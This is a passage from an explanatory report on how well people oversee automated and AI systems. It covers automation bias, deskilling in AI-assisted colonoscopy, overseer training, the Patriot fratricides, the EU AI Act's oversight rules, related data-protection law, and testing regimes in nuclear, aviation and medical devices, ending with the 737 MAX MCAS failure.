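The result attracted a lot of attention, but the study's design is weak. All of the doctors got the AI, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioning that other factors may have influenced the findings. For example, the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer.

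The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower in the second period, and 31% lower once the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex, so differences in age and sex don't explain the fall. But more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their examination, so a change in who was referred could have gone unnoticed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

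Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they hadn't stopped practising. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They more likely got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. In a published reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when they had AI. A reminder or some practice without AI might be enough to correct such a habit, while lost knowledge would need retraining.

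van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, add that doctors may reasonably shift their effort to things the AI doesn't do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital keeps up the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

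Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that if using AI makes doctors less careful without it, part of the benefit measured in trials could come from doctors doing worse in the comparison group. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. A loss as large as the one in Poland would account for most of that gain, though the doctors in the trials may not have used AI often enough to lose that much.

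There is also evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. AI could plausibly teach some doctors what to look for while making others less attentive. A randomised trial could show which effect is larger by repeatedly testing the same doctors without AI, alongside colleagues who never used it.

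### Being warned about failures and experiencing them

The simplest way to prepare overseers for a system's failures is to tell them that it can fail. In Skitka and Mosier's experiment with 144 students, some learned about automation bias before using the cockpit aid. They followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions but were no better at catching events it failed to announce.

This makes sense, because a wrong instruction prompts people to remember the warning, while nothing prompts them when the aid gives no alert. An employer who relies on a warning should therefore expect it to reduce commission errors but have little effect on omission errors.

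*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an automated aid more thoroughly if they have experienced its failures during training. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and some of them had seen the aid fail while learning to use it. The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information people looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but still not everything they should have.

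People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least, so more checking should reduce commission errors. But the experiment was too small to establish that exposing people to failures in training has this effect. It also couldn't show whether people would still check more after months of work with a system that was nearly always right. If overseers learn from experience how often to check, they will gradually unlearn what they learned in training and need to see failures again.

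Showing overseers failures during training can also mislead them if those failures aren't like the real ones. An overseer who has seen the software misread blurred scans will check blurred scans carefully but may trust the software too much on sharp ones.

### Practice on expected and unexpected events

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators. This is probably the most thorough training that any large group of supervisors receives, but its benefits are narrower than they seem. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that their regular training must cover: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form.

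When the events came in their familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. The pilots had practised the responses but had little practice at recognising when to use them, because in training they always knew what was coming.

The 747 study had a similar result. Seven of its 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, but they handled the failed instruments no better than the other pilots did. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

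Neither study trained pilots in a new way, so neither shows that surprising practice works better. But Arthur and colleagues found that people lost about twice as much skill when the test conditions differed from those in training (2.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.94). Only four of the results came from changed conditions, but the difference is consistent with the pilots' trouble with unfamiliar versions of events they had practised. A trainer who already has a simulator can apply this lesson at little extra cost by no longer announcing which failure comes next and by including sessions in which nothing fails.

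### AI-literacy courses

AI literacy courses teach people in general terms how AI works and where it goes wrong. Few trials bear on whether these courses stop people from following wrong advice, and their results are not encouraging.

In *Short-term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some secondary-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text made no significant difference. Students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions, so they seem to have become warier of ChatGPT without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

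A short text is a weak form of training, and schoolchildren aren't professionals. But in the trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), described in an earlier section, a chatbot's errors clearly lowered doctors' scores. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically, so we can't tell from the trial whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. But the trial shows that chatbot errors can still be a large problem after 20 hours of AI training.

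General suspicion has a cost, too. Imagine a system that is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Before a course, overseers correct 40% of its errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its correct recommendations. Afterwards, they correct 60% and wrongly overrule 4%. The course looks successful if the employer counts only corrected errors, since overseers now catch 10 more. But they also spoil 19 more correct recommendations, so the decisions have got worse overall. (If a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a spoiled recommendation, the course was still worthwhile.)

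Overseers need to get better at telling right advice from wrong, and knowing a particular system's weaknesses seems more likely to help with that than knowing how AI works in general. For example, a reviewer who knows that a system misreads handwritten income statements can check those first. A general course could not teach her this, and her employer may have to collect the system's past errors to find it out.

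### What the Patriot crews were taught

Training can also make supervision worse. During the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery, and the aircraft's identification signal wasn't working. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In early April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

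John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who investigated the incidents for the Army, concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crews had practised drills until they could carry them out by rote and had learned to trust the system. He found that they had little training in judging whether the system had correctly identified a track on the screen, although earlier tests had shown that it could misclassify aircraft. The British inquiry likewise found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

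This training suited the heavy missile attack the Army had prepared for, in which a crew that stopped to question each track might be killed before it finished. In 2003, there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, so most of what the system might mistake for an enemy was friendly. The crews had learned to respond at about the same speed whatever the mix of targets. In signal detection terms, their criterion suited a much higher prevalence of enemy missiles than they faced.

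Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even though a person presses the button. He thought that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a simpler one. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about industrial plants.

Training wasn't the only cause. The software used broad criteria to identify a missile, and the battery had poor communications with other units that might have recognised the Tornado. With only one minute and so little information, better judgement might not have saved the aircraft. Still, the crew could hardly have guarded against misclassification if nobody had taught them to look for it.

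### What a training requirement would have to specify

The AI Act expects overseers to have training, but a rule that only requires training could be met by training that does not improve oversight, such as a lecture on the history of neural networks. A useful requirement would specify what the training covers, how it exposes overseers to failures, how often they repeat it and how they show that it worked.

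Training should teach overseers to do the underlying task without the system's help, because an overseer who can't do the task has no independent basis for disagreeing with the system. It should also cover the particular system's known weaknesses, which the provider and the deployer would have to record and update. A software update may change the errors the system makes, and overseers should be retrained when it does. General knowledge of AI can come afterwards if there is time.

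Training should expose people to cases where the system gives wrong advice and cases where it fails to alert them to a problem. The evidence on warnings suggests that people who learn to resist wrong prompts may be no better at noticing missing ones. Trainees shouldn't know which cases contain a failure, and most cases should contain none, or they will learn only to find faults they already expect.

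The right interval between training sessions depends on how much the overseer uses the skill in the meantime. If she never uses it, the estimates above imply that she would keep less than a tenth of her original gain in accuracy by the next session with annual training, and about three-quarters with training every three months. These numbers come from other kinds of skill, so an employer should test some overseers at different times after training and schedule the next session before performance falls too far. The refresher also has to be substantial, since Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore lost skill.

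Regular work without the system can replace some of this training. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. If AI really helps doctors find adenomas in eight more patients out of every 100, then doctors who practise without it during routine work will miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 100 examinations. Practising on recorded cases would avoid this, but it trains judgement better than manual skill.

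Finally, overseers would have to pass a performance test, since hours of attendance do not measure ability. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. An overseer might do well alone and still follow wrong advice, or do well with the system only because the system is good. The test with the system should include cases the system gets wrong and cases it gets right, and count the overseer's mistakes on both. At least part of the test should be unannounced, because the airline pilots performed best when they knew what was coming.

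## What the law assumes about human overseers

The EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must then choose suitable overseers, but the Act doesn't require them to pass a performance test. These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as software that assesses job applicants or borrowers, or that serves as a safety component in a medical device. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

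### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. The table shortens the text of each from the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, and gives a verdict based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| What overseers must be able to do | Ability this presupposes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Staying alert to rare failures | People can learn the limits, but they monitor reliable systems poorly |
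| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Resisting advice that may be wrong | Awareness prevents some errors and leaves many |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Telling right output from wrong | Experts do this better, and explanations rarely help |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Knowing when to disagree | People often override the wrong cases |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Noticing, deciding and acting in time | Realistic with a clear warning and enough time, unreliable otherwise |

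The two halves of point (a) support each other. A welfare officer who knows that the software handles seasonal income badly can look closely at farm workers' claims. But the Act doesn't limit how long she may monitor without a break or how much other work she may do at the same time, and both strongly affect whether she notices a failure. Monitoring cases one at a time also won't reveal discrimination.

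Point (b) requires only that people "remain aware" of a tendency. In the student experiment on warnings, awareness helped when prompts were wrong but not when they were missing. The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), goes further in a non-binding guide, recommending training that ends with an assessment and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives wrong output to test whether people trust it too much. An employer can measure the results of both, whereas awareness is hard to measure.

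Point (c) depends partly on what the provider shows people. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. AESIA recommends that systems use plain language and tell people what would have changed the result. If a system shows that a family would have received aid with a lower income, the overseer can see which rule the software applied, but not whether it read the family's income correctly.

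Providers can easily supply the button that point (d) requires, but it is difficult for overseers to use it in the right cases. The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from using it because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right.

The stop button in point (e) covers only the last step of an intervention. The Act sensibly requires a halt "in a safe state", since stopping can be dangerous. An automated car can pull over, but an insulin pump that simply stops could harm the patient. Software that decides on benefits can stop safely at any moment, but stopping it doesn't reverse any wrong refusals it has already made.

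### Second reviewers, suitable people and AI literacy

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule assumes that the second person will catch mistakes the first one misses. The evidence for this is weak when both know someone else is checking, and somewhat more encouraging when they work independently. A court could read "separately" as requiring independence, but the Act doesn't explicitly bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer.

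Because both people must confirm a match, the rule can reduce false identifications but can't recover matches the software missed. It also means that either person can reject a correct match by mistake.

EU or national law can waive the requirement for two checks as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Yet policing provides some of the clearest evidence that people trust facial recognition matches too much. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

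Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It assumes that employers will provide conditions in which people can do the job. Competence, training, authority and support are the right things to require, but the Act does not specify how much of each is enough. Deployers can also still decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

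From 2014 to 2019, before the Act, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the classification. According to the EDPS, however, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. To enforce Article 26(2) in such an office, a regulator would have to look at caseloads and at what happened to advisers who changed classifications.

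Article 4, on AI literacy, is wider, because it applies to all AI systems and to everyone who operates or uses them on the organisation's behalf. Until July 2026 it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, as far as they could. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires only measures to support its development. It adds that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. (Some summaries still mention a "sufficient level", but the new text has dropped the phrase.)

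This provision assumes that general knowledge of AI makes people better at handling a particular system. The few relevant trials, discussed in the previous section, give little reason to expect general courses to stop people from following wrong advice. The softer wording may therefore reduce safety less than it seems to. Training under Article 26(2) matters more for oversight because it can cover the system that the overseer supervises.

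### When the rules apply, and the state of guidance

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but the duties on oversight of high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

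Systems on the market before these dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A company that buys recruitment software in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

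The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, so providers have a strong reason to want them. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated since publication, the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others, including a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still in development.

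The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. It published them on 19 May 2026, more than three months after they were due, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The Commission states in *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines aren't binding and that others will follow on the requirements themselves and on the duties of providers and deployers. Without those, deployers have no EU-level guidance on how much training or support is "necessary". AESIA's guide covers some of this, but it gives one national agency's view and predates the Omnibus.

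### "Meaningful" human involvement in other laws

The AI Act makes human oversight an additional duty, and the law firm Arthur Cox points out that under the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a person doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. Under data protection law, however, involving a person can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. This gives organisations a reason to add someone who does very little, so the definition of human involvement matters a lot.

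| Law | What counts as human involvement | What follows without it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Under regulators' guidance, a reviewer who can change the decision and considers all the relevant information | A ban on decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person consents |
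| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, which depends partly on how far the decision rests on profiling | Organisations can make most such decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data, but people can respond, contest them and obtain human intervention |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions, with compliance due from 2027 | Someone who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Businesses must give notice before using the system and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

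Article 22 refers only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The word "meaningful" comes from regulators, who wanted to close a loophole. Green quotes 2018 guidance in which European regulators ruled out oversight that is "just a token gesture", and 2020 guidance in which the UK regulator ruled out rubber-stamping. The UK has since put the word "meaningful" into its statute, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

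California's definition is the most specific, and the closest to what human-factors research would suggest, because it requires the reviewer to analyse evidence besides the output. But a reviewer could meet all three of its conditions and still make the decisions worse. None of these laws makes human involvement depend on whether it improves the results.

Some regulators have tried to infer meaningful involvement from how often reviewers disagree with the system. According to Green, under several guidance documents, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But two reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects on the number of errors. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and each reviewer overrides it 50 times. The first overrides 40 of the errors and 10 correct decisions, which reduces the total to 20 errors. The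 second picks cases at random and overrides two or three errors and about 47 correct decisions, which raises the total to about 95.

The EU's highest court has looked instead at how much the automated output influences the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier say the court asked whether the bank's decision was decisively based on the score, even if someone at the bank had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court's approach fits the evidence on automation bias better than a test of formal authority does, though it can be hard to prove what influenced a decision.

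The UK approach relies more on people asking for human intervention after a decision. Green objects that such rights leave it to the person already harmed to seek a review. Many people won't know that they can ask, and a family that has lost its benefits may have to wait months for an answer.

### Green's two flaws

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Twenty of the documents restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

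The evidence doesn't support the law's assumptions about human overseers. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them. Where people have real discretion, they often use it badly. For example, American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations and training are usually considered part of "meaningful" oversight, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

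The second flaw follows from the first. If officials believe a person will catch an algorithm's errors, they may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject. They can also hold frontline staff responsible for its failures, a problem a later section examines.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them. If they change some sentences, judges need to know which scores to distrust, and the evidence suggests judges are bad at this.

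The first flaw he identifies is well supported as a warning but too sweeping as a general finding. He didn't review the experiments systematically, and he mentions evidence that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It is also hard to tell when an override is a mistake. A judge who detains someone against the software's recommendation may know something relevant that the software doesn't use, although this doesn't explain well the racial differences in these decisions among defendants with the same score. The survey includes the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act but predates the final text.

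Green also argues that if the court wouldn't have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, there was little evidence for allowing it with oversight. This doesn't follow for every system, because even mediocre oversight can make a system worth using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system brings benefits worth 100 and its errors do harm worth 110. Overseers who prevent a fifth of the harm reduce it to 88, which makes the system worth using if their wages and the harm from their own mistakes total less than 12. If they prevent only a twentieth, the harm is still 104.5, and the agency shouldn't use the system. The agency therefore needs to know how much harm its overseers prevent, and it can't get that figure from a policy document.

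For this reason, Green's remedy is more persuasive than his general pessimism. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

### Awareness of bias as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier focus on Article 14(4)(b), which is, as far as they know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act doesn't mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice. A provider could try to protect itself by having the system display constant warnings that its output may be wrong. Overseers would then override the system more often, which would harm the deployer and the people whose applications were wrongly refused.

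The Act places the duty to raise awareness of automation bias on the provider, which controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and decides how to hold staff accountable. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must raise awareness too, because the "necessary" competence and training in Article 26(2) should reflect Article 14. Their reading is reasonable, but Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, and courts will have few chances to settle the question before the rules apply.

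Enforcement will be difficult under either reading. Nobody can observe awareness directly, and one bad decision doesn't prove bias, because people also make mistakes without any advice. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers get 20% of cases wrong on their own and 50% wrong when the software misleads them. An investigator would need about 40 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, the investigator would have to go through about 4,000 cases to find 40 wrong recommendations.

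The investigator must also know which recommendations were wrong, and in some areas people disagree about this. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that considers a hiring system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has also relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds. If the overseer accepts the list, it is hard to say whether she was biased towards the software or had a reasonable view of fairness.

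Courts will probably rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias and how quickly they approved each decision. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. These logs help, but a pattern of discrimination may take longer than six months to come to light.

Some systems may be exempt from these duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed area, such as education or credit, poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a person can still sway their decision. The exemption therefore rests on the assumption that people resist automated advice, despite the warning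 in Article 14 that they may not.

They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases, so that the rules could change as the evidence does. But standards bodies have already missed two deadlines, and the research wouldn't give them a clear answer on some questions, such as whether to hide advice until people have made their own judgement.

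### The Supervisor's twelve assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and under the AI Act it will also supervise the AI systems they use. Its 2025 paper describes twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight but doesn't offer a legal interpretation of the Act.

Two of the law's assumptions concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over control when it encounters something unusual. Seven concern people and systems together: that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that operators have the authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, that operators have adequate means to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make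 up for a bad system. The last three concern the operators: that they know what to do, can do it, and have suitable intentions.

The point about intentions covers something most human-factors experiments leave out, because their participants usually have no reason to want a bad outcome. The EDPS's example is Robodebt, an Australian programme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers set targets that rewarded quantity over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper check. Better displays or more training would probably have made little difference, because the employer wanted staff to hurry.

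Some of the other examples are less convincing as evidence about overseers. Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illness, but it gave advice directly to patients, so this was mainly a failure to refer people to a doctor. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS criticises the regulator's outside advisory group for having no power to change how the algorithm was used. That is a serious failure of governance, but the group wasn't reviewing individual grades as an overseer would. Because the paper collects cases that went wrong, it can show that each assumption is unsafe but not how often oversight fails.

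The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, freedom to disagree and suitable intentions. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first three, at least on paper. Neither directly addresses intentions, although a regulator could argue that Robodebt's staff lacked the "necessary support".

### What the Act can say in its defence

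Article 14 requires systems to enable people to oversee them "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't assume that they will always succeed, although much of this criticism is based on that reading. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator can demand more for an insulin pump than for software that sorts applications. The Act also names automation bias, so its drafters clearly didn't think that people judge automated advice with perfect independence.

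It is unclear how much the word "enable" reduces what providers must do. Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard. If the courts agree, a provider that only displays a warning about automation bias won't have done enough, though it might have if they give more weight to "enabled". The first reading fits the Act's purpose better, since oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks, which a warning with no effect doesn't do.

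The better defence is that the Act combines oversight with other safeguards, including requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. The EDPS also sees oversight as one of several complementary measures. An overseer who catches only some failures can still be useful if the system is already fairly safe.

But this arrangement resembles the one Bainbridge criticised. Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant in particular for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". Overseers are left with the failures that other safeguards couldn't prevent, much as Bainbridge's operators were left with the tasks that designers couldn't automate. Better safeguards make these failures rarer, and people miss a larger share of failures when they are rare.

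The invented overseer from earlier sections considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, and she catches 38% of the faults when 2% of cases are faulty. If other safeguards remove 90% of the faults, only about 0.2% of the remaining cases are faulty, and with her best strategy she catches about 11% of the remaining faults. Out of 1,000 original faults, the safeguards stop 900 and she stops 11, so the system would have to be almost safe enough without her.

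## Testing whether oversight works in practice

An employer can give an overseer training, a stop button and the authority to use it, and still not know whether she would catch a failure. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act describe what overseers need, but they don't require anyone to measure how well overseers perform. Some older safety rules do require proof of performance.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe ways to check compliance that range from checklists to empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist checks, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an empirical test, researchers watch overseers work with the system and record which errors they catch. A checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every item and still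 have an overseer who misses most failures. Tests are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply in a different workplace.

### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects companies to show that crews can run a new control room safely. Its staff judge the evidence against a guide, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012).

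The company first chooses the situations to test, including normal operation, equipment failures, accidents, and periods when operators have to monitor an important automatic system. Some scenarios must be hard for people in particular, such as a burst of signals after a long quiet spell, and some should be designed to cause errors, to see whether the crew recovers. The company shouldn't fill the test with textbook accidents or scenarios it expects to go well. It then checks on paper that the displays and controls provide what each task needs, and fixes any significant problems before bringing in a crew.

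The main test takes place in a simulator that closely reproduces the control room, including its noise, the delays in its data and the displays the scenario doesn't require. No one who worked on the design may be on the test team. The participants are licensed operators, not engineers or instructors, and the company can't pick crews known to be good. The operators receive normal training but don't rehearse the scenarios.

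Before the test, the company sets a pass mark for each important measure and explains its basis. It also measures workload and situation awareness to help explain any failure. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company must resolve the problem before the design is accepted. It must also state the test's limits, for example that simulator crews feel no pressure to keep the plant producing.

Some accident analyses rely on operators doing something by hand within a fixed time. Guidance from the NRC (2016) sets two conditions for these actions. The crews' average time must not exceed the company's earlier estimate, and each crew's time plus a safety margin must be shorter than the time available. Suppose the estimate is 10 minutes, the margin is 5, the time available is 20, and four crews take 7, 8, 9 and 16 minutes. Their average of 10 minutes meets the first condition, but the slowest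 crew's time plus the margin is 21 minutes, which fails the second.

The margin matters because a few successes don't show that an action is reliable. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide on responding to fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible, but it counts as reliable only if different crews succeed repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions.

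After the plant opens, the company must also monitor whether operators can still perform these actions, since skills fade and designs change. It doesn't have to repeat the full simulator test.

This is the most thorough of the three regimes, but it would be hard to copy for most AI systems. A nuclear plant costs billions, has a known set of operators and changes slowly, whereas a recruitment tool may have thousands of users in different companies and receive an update every month.

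### Flight decks and medical devices

The US rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1302, and its European counterpart, CS 25.1302, require the manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely do all their tasks with the flight-deck equipment. The manufacturer must consider each piece of equipment alone and in combination with the rest. The equipment must behave predictably, let pilots intervene in a way that suits the task, and, as far as practicable, help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

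In practice, the manufacturer lists the pilots' tasks and identifies what is new or complicated about the equipment. It then agrees with the authority on how to show that each requirement is met. Comparison with an approved design may be enough for a familiar switch, while a new automated function may need trials with pilots in a simulator or in the aircraft. This focuses effort where surprises are most likely, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise what is new. The rule also sets no minimum success rate for pilots.

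Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors, a medical device manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those where an error could seriously harm someone, such as setting the dose on an insulin pump. It then tries out early designs with users and corrects what goes wrong. In the final test, people like the intended users perform all the critical tasks with the finished design in realistic conditions. They receive only the training that real users would get, with time to forget some of it before the test.

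The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. Observers record errors and near misses, then interview the participants to find out why they happened. The manufacturer must decide whether a better design could prevent each error. Fifteen people are enough to reveal most of the common problems, but far too few to measure how often rare ones occur.

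### What Boeing's tests left out

Tests can also give false reassurance. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A high reading from either of two sensors that measure the angle of the airflow could activate MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

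Boeing classified mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, act immediately to counter it and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the expected response time was four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

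Boeing tested how pilots responded to an MCAS failure by making the stabiliser move in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this failure. On a real flight, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so pilots had to recognise several problems at once instead of the single one Boeing had tested.

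Three crews faced the real failure. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements before noticing the pattern. The captain cut power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but didn't fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

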